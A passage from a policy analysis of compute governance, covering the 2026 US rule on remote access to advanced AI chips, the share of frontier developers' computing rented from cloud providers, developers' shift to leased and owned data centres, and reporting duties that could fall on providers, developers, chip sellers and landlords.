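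The part on remote access applies worldwide. Anyone who exports advanced chips or servers, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know the equipment is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. The department decides applications case by case.

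### Why the threshold is about 758 chips

Dividing the threshold by the TPP of an H100 gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

A data centre can therefore rent at most 757 H100s to a restricted company without reaching the threshold. National Law Review calculates that it takes only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 223 of its B300s, to reach it.

The threshold counts only what restricted companies can use, so the size of the data centre does not matter. Under this part of the rule, a site with 20,000 H100s can rent 700 to a Chinese company without a licence.

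This is a small cluster for frontier AI. Running at 40% of full speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which was never enforced, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The low threshold makes it harder for a Chinese developer to assemble a large training run from many small contracts, but it also covers companies that only want to run a popular chatbot.

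TPP measures speed, while Egan and Heim's threshold counts total computation. A restricted company that rents 700 H100s for three years never exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, but it can do over twelve times as much computation as one that exceeds that limit by renting 2,000 for a month. A speed threshold is easier to apply, though, because a provider can check it when the customer places the order, without keeping a running total.

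An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing power over several sites if they are "linked data centers", meaning that physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, it has access to about 12.7 million TPP, which puts the operator over the threshold. If the sites are separate, each is well below it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, tells operators with several sites to consider whether to separate restricted customers' computing power from the rest.

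According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule is unclear about whether to combine the chips rented by unrelated Chinese companies at the same site, such as two companies renting 400 H100s each. A data centre with a hundred small Chinese customers could be far above or far below the threshold, depending on whether their chips are counted together.

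### What the chip seller has to find out

The rule is about cloud computing, but much of the pressure to comply with it comes from the companies that sell the chips. Suppose an American company wants to sell servers to a data centre in Japan. It needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of a restricted use, which in US export law includes being aware that such a use is highly probable. To show that it lacked this knowledge, the seller has to find out how the data centre checks its own customers. These checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly.

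If the data centre refuses to provide this information, or doesn't have it, the Commerce Department presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use. The seller then has to resolve the problem, get a licence or give up the sale. This is stricter than the oil price cap, which let an insurer rely in good faith on a shipowner's signed statement. Here the seller is supposed to look at how the data centre does its screening.

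The duties continue after delivery. If the Japanese data centre later starts renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted companies, the rule treats the change as a new transfer, although the chips haven't moved. The data centre then needs a licence, even if it played no part in importing the chips. The seller also has to warn the buyer about this in advance, according to a second article in National Law Review (2026).

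Operators may also have to consider whom their customers are working for. For example, a company in Singapore might rent 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a Chinese firm. The Singapore company is not restricted, but the rule applies if the operator knows about the arrangement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need new contract terms that let them ask what their customers do for others. Chip counts and traffic patterns do not provide this information.

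The same difficulty affects the rule's only exception for a particular use. A restricted company can rent computing power above the threshold if it is for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content, and the supplier reports the arrangement to the Commerce Department. The system must do nothing else, and it can't generate new content. But a provider that sees 2,000 chips in use can't easily tell whether they are being used to recommend videos or train a chatbot, so it will probably depend on what the customer tells it.

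A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 puts similar duties on buyers in China. It allows some chip sales to China on conditions that include "rigorous" customer screening by the recipient to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips (Federal Register, 2026).

### The 50% test and the February deadline

In the new rule, the Commerce Department also says that its 2023 rule already required a licence if a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of the centre's total computing power. It says companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure".

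The two tests catch different data centres. Here each site is outside the United States and rents to one Chinese company.

| H100s at the site | Rented to the Chinese company | Over 12,000,000 TPP? | Over 50% of the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | No (4.7 million) | Yes (75%) |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes (23.7 million) | Yes (75%) |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | Yes (31.7 million) | No (10%) |

The first site would be outside the new threshold, but it may have been in breach of the old rule since its chips arrived. Many operators had thought they were acting lawfully, and National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting. Morrison Foerster calls the department's statements about past data centre projects "contestable".

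Data centres that were already providing a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that they must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though the Commerce Department probably means the same 12,000,000 TPP. A data centre that misses the deadline could face restrictions on future chip exports.

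### The dispute over legal authority

The Commerce Department's power to do all of this is doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports of goods, software and technology. The department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

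It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), finds it notable that the department claimed the authority anyway. The firm also sees signs of disagreement inside the government, because the department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

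The department's best argument is that the rule controls hardware. A seller needs a licence to send chips to a data centre that will use them in a certain way, and export controls have long depended on what a buyer will do with a product. Bureau of Industry and Security officials describe the new control as a "logical extension" of existing ones. The argument is much weaker when a data centre takes on a new customer years after delivery, because the data centre is then supplying only computing power.

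If somebody sues, the result may depend on how a court reads the word "transfer", just as the Tornado Cash and gun kit cases depended on the wording of older statutes. But many foreign data centres will probably comply whatever they think of the law, because they need to buy more American chips.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply to data centres inside the United States. A provider may need a licence to give a Chinese company access to 2,000 H100s if the chips are in Japan, but not under this rule if they are in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the Virginia provider to identify the customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed extending such checks to American customers, at least above a frontier threshold, and no federal rule does that either.

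The screening also leaves out nearly everyone without ties to a restricted country. A British or Indian developer can rent as many chips as it likes unless it is working for a restricted company. The provider may have to check who owns the developer, but nobody has to report the training run or ask what the model will be able to do.

For the same reason, the rule doesn't cover American developers' own training, whether they rent or own their chips. An American developer that trains a model on 100,000 of its own H100s in Texas uses about 132 times the threshold, but it exports nothing and has no cloud provider to screen it.

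## How much frontier AI computing runs without a cloud provider

A rule that made cloud providers screen American developers would cover only the computing that those developers rent. At the end of 2025, the five largest frontier developers rented roughly half of the computing they used. That share could soon fall, because Anthropic and OpenAI, which have been the big renters, now plan their own data centres. But SpaceX has begun to rent out the data centres it built.

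### What the five developers used in December 2025

The best public figures come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. It estimates how much computing each developer used for research, training and inference. The last column summarises where each developer got its chips.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main source of computing |
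|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own data centres |

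OpenAI has published the total electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to H100-equivalents by assuming a mix of Nvidia chips. The figure for Google DeepMind is much less certain. According to Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, but does not say how it divides the rest between DeepMind and uses such as ranking advertisements.

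### The coverage calculation

Suppose that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI did all of their computing in-house, and that OpenAI and Anthropic rented all of theirs. Google does own a cloud business, but if the law told it to screen DeepMind, it would only be checking itself. The medians add up to 6,127,000 H100-equivalents, so the rented share was

(1,743,000 + 1,190,000) ÷ 6,127,000 ≈ 48%.

The other 52% had no outside provider. If Anthropic moved half of its computing in-house, the rented share would fall to about 38%. If OpenAI did so too, it would fall to about 24%.

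These percentages are rough upper limits on what screening could cover. The rented share would be 30% if the two renters were at the low ends of their intervals and the other three were at the high ends, and 64% in the reverse case. Either extreme would require all five estimates to be far off in the right directions, so the true share is probably well inside that range.

The estimate that 48% of computing was rented in December also assumes that each developer rents either all of its computing or none, which is too simple. Meta signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025. It is not publicly known how much of its AI lab's computing these deals supplied, but if they supplied a quarter, the rented share would have been 52%. SpaceX has since agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and it also rents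 capacity to Google. Moving Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December figures would raise the rented share from 48% to about 53%. A developer that builds more than it needs can therefore become an intermediary, which increases the share of computing that screening through providers could cover.

A bigger problem is that the figures include computing used for purposes other than training. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference. In 2024, most of its R&D computing went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produce its models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude. If those shares also held in December 2025, the two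 companies had fairly similar amounts of computing for this work (about 870,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI and 790,000 at Anthropic), although OpenAI had nearly 50% more in total.

A developer that has its own computing and also rents from cloud providers can also choose where to train. If Anthropic moved half of its computing in-house and did all of its training there, cloud providers would see none of that training, even though Anthropic could still be one of the world's largest cloud customers.

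### A few large owners, some of them developers

Screening would at least involve only a few large companies, which would be far easier to supervise than several thousand banks. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The 71% is a share of all AI computing, though, and the five frontier developers probably used less than half of that. It also includes computing that the companies own but don't sell as a cloud service. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing, or nearly half of what the five companies own. Google keeps much of its share for itself, and Meta has no cloud division, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models, though their labs appear less advanced.

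Google would have conflicting interests if it had to screen Anthropic. It rents chips to Anthropic, has invested in it, buys its products and competes with it. Tuch worried about other gatekeepers having this kind of financial stake in their clients.

### From renting to owning

Developers can move in-house by degrees:

1. Rented service: the provider owns and runs the chips, and many customers share the site. It can count the developer's chip-hours and cut it off.
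2. Dedicated cluster: the provider still owns and runs the chips, but one developer uses all of them. The provider can see and refuse as much as before.
3. Leased building with own chips: a landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and the developer installs and runs the chips. The landlord can see how much electricity the site uses, but has no accounts or chip-hours to check.
4. Owned site: the developer also owns the building, so there is no landlord either.

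At the third step, outside parties can no longer see or refuse the work. A landlord could switch off the power, but would normally need a breach of the lease to justify it, and would know too little about the computing to tell whether it breached the lease.

Legal ownership of the chips matters less than who runs them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a dedicated site under construction where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch projects that the site will hold about 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, nearly three times OpenAI's total supply in December 2025. Oracle could in principle screen OpenAI, but refusing it would leave the site without a tenant.

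By contrast, Anthropic will lease some chips from a company that only finances them. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a new company to buy $63 billion of chips and networking equipment from the chip maker Broadcom, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The new company will own the equipment but has no obvious reason to monitor how Anthropic uses it.

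### Anthropic's move towards its own capacity

Anthropic rented from cloud providers until early 2026, when it hired former Google data centre managers and discussed securing at least 10 GW over several years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans*. CNA's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* reported that by June Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases for American sites with a combined capacity above 1 GW, and planned to manage the sites itself. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes early talks to lease up to 1 GW directly from a developer that Apollo Global Management controls, as part of a major effort to depend less on cloud providers.

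Some of this has since become firmer. In August, Macquarie (2026), an investment company, announced a joint platform called Theseus Infrastructure that will build data centres and lease them to Anthropic. In October, Anthropic signed a lease in Nova Scotia, its first in Canada, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs lease for first Canadian data center*. Later that month, Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing, in which it calls the strategy "Anthropic Direct" and says it expects the strategy to make up a growing share of its computing investment.

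Meanwhile, Anthropic kept signing large rental contracts. The table sets some of them beside its newer leases.

| Arrangement | Reported size | Who runs the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale, West Virginia | 460 megawatts (MW), $45 billion over six years | Nscale, a cloud provider |
| Lambda, Texas | 350 MW, $35 billion | Lambda, a cloud provider |
| SpaceX, two agreements | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | SpaceX |
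| TeraWulf, Kentucky | 401 MW for 20 years | Probably Anthropic |
| Anthropic Direct | $125.2 billion in rent over five years | Unclear |

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* describes the Lambda deal, which has both a landlord and a cloud provider. Hut 8 is developing the site, and Lambda will provide the computing. In October, Nscale was also in talks to sell Anthropic a second building's worth of capacity for about another $45 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale, Anthropic in talks for new $45 bil. AI cloud deal* (2026). So Anthropic is adding its own capacity on top of what it rents, at least for now.

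Anthropic Direct is hard to place on the list of steps. According to the June report, Anthropic would manage the sites. But Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, writes that outside partners will provide the buildings and power, manage the data centres and lease Anthropic the computing it needs. What "manage" covers may depend on a few lines in each contract. If it means only looking after the power and cooling, this is the third step and nobody outside Anthropic can screen the work. If the partners also run the servers, the arrangement is closer to a dedicated cluster, and they could do what Oracle can do in New Mexico.

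Anthropic's total capacity is also growing so fast that a large in-house project could still be a small share of it. *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) gives that capacity as 1.4 GW for 2025, 5 GW for 2026 and 9.5 GW for 2027. One gigawatt of direct leases would have been most of the 2025 total but about a tenth of the 2027 total. The scenario in which Anthropic moves half its capacity in-house is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast.

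### OpenAI's building plans

OpenAI's plans are larger, but it is less clear who will run the chips. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported one lease in August. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* lists 3 GW in Georgia and 8 GW in Ohio, on top of more than 10 GW of earlier commitments. The Ohio site may be the SB Energy campus, with its size reported differently. Even 8 GW is more than four times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

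In November, OpenAI promised to limit its use of non-disclosure agreements with public officials at future campuses that it "itself owns and operates", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI expects to reach the fourth step at some sites. It made the promise two days after midterm elections in which many winning candidates had campaigned against data centres. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* reports that OpenAI's finance chief said the same week that the expansion would continue.

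Both companies still typically rent, according to NDTV Profit. Many of the announced sites have not been built, and some may never be. The amended prospectus lists $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments as conditional or terminable, according to the AI finance newsletter *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

### What a frontier-scale site costs

A site of a few hundred megawatts is large enough to train a frontier model. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 920,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, so 460 megawatts would have supported about 420,000. Newer chips do more computation with the same power.

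The Nscale contract costs $45 billion for 460 MW over six years, or about $16.3 million per megawatt per year. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, also puts recent rentals at about $16 million, compared with about $2 million for a "powered shell", a building with electricity but no chips. At the lower price, a 460 MW shell would cost about $5.5 billion over six years.

A developer that left Nscale would mainly save the provider's profit, not the other $39.5 billion, because it would still have to pay for the chips and the staff who run them. If that profit were 20% of the rental price (an invented figure), the developer would save $9 billion over six years. That is a good reason for a very large customer to leave, but it is far less than the comparison between $16 million and $2 million suggests.

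Few companies can raise this much money, so few can leave cloud providers. But a developer doesn't need all of it in advance. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Other companies pay for the buildings and chips first and recover the money through rent. Unlike Russia, which had to buy its tankers, Anthropic can move in-house on credit, as long as lenders believe it will keep earning enough to pay.

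### How long a site takes to build

A large new site usually takes years, because the developer needs land, a grid connection, substations and cooling before it can switch on any chips. Microsoft withdrew from one Nscale project after grid connection problems pushed the expected date for power into the 2030s. TeraWulf expects to deliver Anthropic's 401 MW in Kentucky across 2027 and 2028, according to a July filing cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

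Installing the chips is much quicker. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, said in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to start earning money from new chips. By the end of that year it took only weeks. A developer that finds a finished building with power can therefore have chips running much sooner than one that has to construct a building first.

This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic are looking at existing sites of 20–30 MW in the Nordic countries, and Anthropic in Britain as well. They reportedly want these sites for inference, which can run on smaller clusters in different places. A site of this size would be too slow for today's largest training runs, but it could still train a model that reaches the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. At OpenAI's ratio, 25 MW supports about 23,000 H100-equivalents, which could do that many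 operations in roughly four months at 40% of full speed.

Local opposition may slow construction further. It blocked 45 American data centre projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The governor-elect of Texas supports a moratorium on new sites, but this would not necessarily keep developers using cloud providers, because it would stop the providers from building too.

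### Why the developers are moving

Price is part of the explanation. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it expects "long-term economic advantages" from the direct strategy, and the Financial Times' *Inside the $900bn data centre bet behind Anthropic’s IPO* (2026) describes the company as racing to cut its computing costs.

Supply may be more urgent. Anthropic says its customers consistently want more computing than it can provide, and its cloud suppliers need chips for their own AI products. Epoch reported in May that the price of renting chips had risen by about 30% that year. A company this short of capacity has reasons to sign with cloud providers and landlords at the same time, as Anthropic has done.

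Relying on other companies for computing also reduces a developer's control. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first, and that they may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. The SpaceX contracts carry a more direct risk, because either side can end them on 90 days' notice. A regulator would want to use a provider's insight into a developer and its power to cut that developer off, but Anthropic has commercial reasons to avoid both even without a screening rule.

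None of the evidence shows that screening rules caused any of these moves. Both the 2024 proposal and the remote access rule target foreign companies, and the first reports of Anthropic's plans came about nine months before the remote access rule. Google and Meta owned huge numbers of chips for search, advertising and other businesses as well as for their AI labs. In the haulage model, all these companies resemble the customers that use 1,100 units and buy their own lorries before anyone proposes a rule.

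A future rule could still speed up the move in-house. A developer that already worries about what its suppliers learn would probably dislike having to tell them more, but nobody has measured how much a developer would pay to avoid doing so.

Chinese companies are a better place to look for an effect, since the November rule targets them. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was considering a larger data centre project in Brazil in early November, according to a Bloomberg report that The Indian Express cites. The rule took effect about two weeks later, so ByteDance can't have been responding to a rule already in force. The rule also restricts chip exports to Brazil. If ByteDance goes ahead, it will matter who owns the chips, who runs them and whether the plan changed after 19 November.

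## Which lessons apply to AI training, and what rules follow from them

When a person moves bitcoin to a self-custody wallet or a developer trains on its own chips, regulated firms have nothing to screen. The two cases have little else in common, so a rule that fails for wallets may work well for data centres. The table compares the main cases with AI training.

| | Self-custody wallets | Payment firms | Home-made guns | Russia's tankers | In-house AI training |
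|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of self-supply** | Close to nothing | Little for the customer | A few hundred dollars | About $10 billion | Billions of dollars for a large site, often payable as rent |
| **Number of actors** | Anyone with a phone | Many customers, a few large firms | Thousands of separate buyers | One government and its partners | Five large developers and some smaller ones |
| **Public trace** | Every transfer, without names | None | None until police find the gun | The ship, but not the price of its cargo | The building, but not the training run |
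| **Outside suppliers still needed** | Exchanges to cash out, stablecoin issuers | Banks | Kit sellers, unless the maker can print the parts | Sellers of old tankers, ports, refiners | Chip makers, power companies, often a landlord |
| **Main motive** | Privacy, distrust of exchanges, sometimes evasion | Convenience | A hobby, or avoiding the background check | Avoiding the price cap | Cost, supply and control |
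| **Time to bypass** | Minutes | Several years | About five years to become common | About 18 months | Years for a new site, weeks or months in a finished building |

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The tanker fleet is the closest match to AI training. In both cases, a few large users account for most of the activity, and each can afford to do without the intermediaries. Google DeepMind used about a quarter of the five largest developers' computing at the end of 2025. A regulator that misses one developer in five may miss the most capable model in the world, whereas a bank regulator usually loses very little by missing one customer in a thousand.

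Unlike Russia, which bought its tankers to defeat the price cap, developers are building data centres for reasons that would exist without any screening rule. Shoppers likewise moved to payment apps for reasons other than avoiding regulation. Loosening the rules for cloud providers would therefore do little to bring developers back.

The comparison with wallets fails on identity because anyone can open a wallet without giving a name, while a frontier data centre has a known owner and a grid connection, and sometimes appears in a stock market prospectus. When the Commerce Department proposed reporting duties for the largest models and clusters in September 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds (Federal Register, 2024), which is few enough for a government to contact directly.

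Past training runs are harder to investigate than past cryptocurrency transactions. Once investigators link a wallet to a suspect, they can read its whole history on the public ledger, even years later. The buildings and equipment at a data centre don't show whether its chips trained a model last month or answered customers' questions. Unless a rule requires someone to record training runs as they happen, the only records will be the developer's own, which the developer can delete.

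So AI training is easier to regulate directly than cryptocurrency, but harder to investigate afterwards. Four designs follow, and they differ mainly in who has to report.

### Screening by cloud providers alone

A law that relied only on cloud providers would require them to report and would place no duties on developers. At the end of 2025, such a law could have covered at most about 48% of the five developers' computing, and only if it applied to American customers. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal applied only to foreign customers. It would have covered none of the five developers' training, because all five belong to American companies.

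That proposal did contain a power to refuse service. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Fist, 2024) describes "special measures" that would have let the department order providers to restrict a foreign customer, or all customers in a country, over malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had up to 180 days to comply, so a large training run, which can take as little as two months, could finish before the restriction took effect.

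Customers can also disguise themselves. Fist points out that anyone who can afford a frontier training run can also pay for shell companies and false documents. But the main weakness of screening is that a developer can openly and legally leave its cloud provider.

### Owners as providers to themselves

*Governing Through the Cloud* anticipated this problem by defining a compute provider broadly enough to include a company like Meta, which mostly supplies its own compute. It argues that a developer should not escape the rules by labelling its use as internal. Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and record their own compute use, but wanted more research first.

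Under this design, Meta's data centre staff would screen Meta's AI lab roughly as Oracle could screen OpenAI. Meta could easily identify the customer, would have better records than any outside provider, and could send reports. But the power to refuse service would matter very little, because a company is unlikely to cut off the lab for which it built the data centre.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 imposed a simpler duty, requiring anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to tell the government its location and computing power (Federal Register, 2023). Including possession is useful because a developer may run chips that a finance company owns.

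The order's interim threshold applied to machines in a single data centre, linked by very fast connections, with a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. That is about 101,000 H100s if each does 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or half as many if officials count 8-bit operations. At 40% of full speed, 101,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

The Commerce Department collected some of this information through a mandatory survey in January 2024, then proposed to collect it every quarter. Executive Order 14148 revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025 (*House Document 119-28*), which removed the main basis for the quarterly proposal. As of the end of 2025, US law appears to have imposed no general duty to report a large cluster.

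If the duty had survived, it would probably have covered most of the computing the five developers used. Cloud providers would have reported the clusters they rented out, while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would have reported their own. The exact share is unclear because the estimates of each developer's total computing do not show how much was in clusters above the threshold.

Smaller sites would have fallen outside it, including a 25-megawatt site that could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months. A developer could also split one run across several buildings. The 2024 proposal dropped the words about a single data centre, so officials might have been able to count linked buildings together.

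The larger problem is that a cluster report describes only equipment. It shows that a company could train a frontier model, but not whether it has trained one or what that model can do.

### A direct duty on developers

A duty on developers to report training runs applies whether they rent, lease or own the chips, so moving training in-house does not change who has to report.

Executive Order 14110 also included this kind of duty. Companies developing models above the threshold, 10^26 operations for most models, had to report their training plans, security measures, who held the finished model's weights (its internal numbers) and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. At the end of 2025, such a duty would have covered any run above the threshold by any of the five developers. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of them, had enough chips to do 10^26 operations in under five days if it used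 them all at 40% of full speed.

Answering the Commerce Department's questions would also have taken relatively little time. The department estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, or about 330 hours each if shared among 15 companies. By comparison, the FDIC expected each bank and its partners to spend 2,200 hours in the first year of its record-keeping rule.

The European Union places duties directly on developers. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and are the only ones described here that were in force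 at the end of that year.

The developer also has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that notice is due this early because training takes considerable planning and developers set aside the computing power in advance. The Commission can still designate a model that it finds out about without being notified, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

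None of this depends on who owns the chips. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission treats a model's life as starting with the first large training run, so a developer that plans to sell a model cannot ignore the rules until launch. A developer that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own use may be outside the law.

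California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, closes part of that gap. Under the law, a company counts as a frontier developer once it starts a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters when training is in-house because employees may be the only people who can see what the company is doing.

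New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027, and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Both state laws mainly cover how developers manage risk. Neither is designed to ensure that officials hear about a training run before it starts, but a cloud provider could tell them.

A direct duty fails when the developer lies, stays silent or is out of reach. California and Europe can do little to enforce one against a foreign developer that does no business in either place. The developer also measures its own training run, so it may be tempted to choose a counting method that keeps the run below the threshold.

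### Duties on chip sellers and landlords

A company that trains in-house still has to get its chips from somewhere. A rule could require the seller to report every large order to the government, with the buyer's name, the number of chips and the delivery address, and require the buyer to report any resale. This would resemble the rule for gun kits.

American export controls already use sellers in this way. Under the January 2026 rule on some chip sales to China, the exporter must describe the buyer's customer screening to the Commerce Department and list intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The remote access rule makes sellers ask similar questions about data centres worldwide. But neither rule applies to an American developer building in Texas, because the developer exports nothing.

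If a duty to report chip sales had begun at the end of 2025, it would have covered none of the chips that the five developers were using then. Its coverage would have grown quickly, though. Anthropic's capacity is expected to rise from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 9.5 in 2027, so at least 85% of the 2027 total would have been added after the rule began. Governments that acted late on Russia's tankers did not have this advantage, because Russia could keep using a fleet it had already bought.

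The duty would have to cover more than Nvidia's sales. Google designs chips that it uses in its own data centres, and no sale takes place when one part of a company supplies another. The government could reach these chips through the factories that make them. According to The Vanguard USA, the remote access rule already requires foreign chip factories to check who owns or controls their customers.

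Sellers can influence what their customers do, but they also want to keep selling. Nvidia reportedly told its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49% of new business, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*. That cap is a real restriction, but it is just below the 50% test in the Commerce Department's reading of its 2023 rule. It seems to have been chosen to stay under the threshold, like the importer's deposits of $9,500.

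A seller also has less power over a buyer after delivery. A stablecoin issuer can freeze a token years after creating it, whereas a chip maker normally has no way to switch off a chip it has sold. The chip maker can threaten to withhold the next order, but this works only while the developer wants more chips.

Landlords and data centre operators could report too. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that a law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many AI chips they import. The law was only a plan, and Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) presented it more cautiously. The bill should reach Parliament in 2027, and the disclosure would cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*.

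If Malaysia passes the law, a chip count could cover in-house as well as rented computing, since the chips are in the building either way. It would be much less useful for finding out who uses them. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times says that operators which provide only the building may know little about the ultimate users, and that most have confidentiality agreements with their clients.

In *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, Tan (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. If the report is right, the landlord, the operator and the user were three different companies, and YTL could have reported the right number of chips without naming Alibaba. Megaspeed, which owns Speedmatrix, says it takes its export control obligations "extremely seriously".

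Electricity figures would help only a little. Tom's Hardware calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone. Its article *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* also warns that a lack of physical audits could undermine the plan. Johari said that some tenants had imported chips and later sent them abroad, so import figures may not show where the chips are now.

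### One training run, before and after a move

Suppose an American developer rents 120,000 H100s in one cluster for a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. At 40% of full speed, the run takes about 49 days. For its next model, the developer leases a building, buys 120,000 H100s and does a run of the same size there.

| Who has the duty | Rented cluster | Leased building with own chips |
|---|---|---|
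| **Cloud provider** | Reports the customer, the chips and the dates, and can stop the run | Knows only that a customer has left |
| **Owner or operator of the cluster** | The cloud provider reports its location and size | The developer reports its location and size |
| **Developer** | Reports the run and its safety tests | Reports the same things |
| **Chip seller** | Reports a delivery to the cloud provider | Reports a delivery to the developer |

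A chip seller's report becomes more useful when a developer stops renting from a cloud provider and buys its own chips. The seller can then name the developer and say where the chips went, whereas before it could name only the cloud provider, which may have hundreds of customers. A government that keeps sales records therefore learns more from the seller once the cloud provider can no longer report on the developer.

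However, nobody else has the cloud provider's ability to stop a training run. The seller can refuse only before delivery, and the landlord could stop a run only by cutting off the electricity. To stop a run in the leased building, officials need the legal authority to order the developer to stop it.

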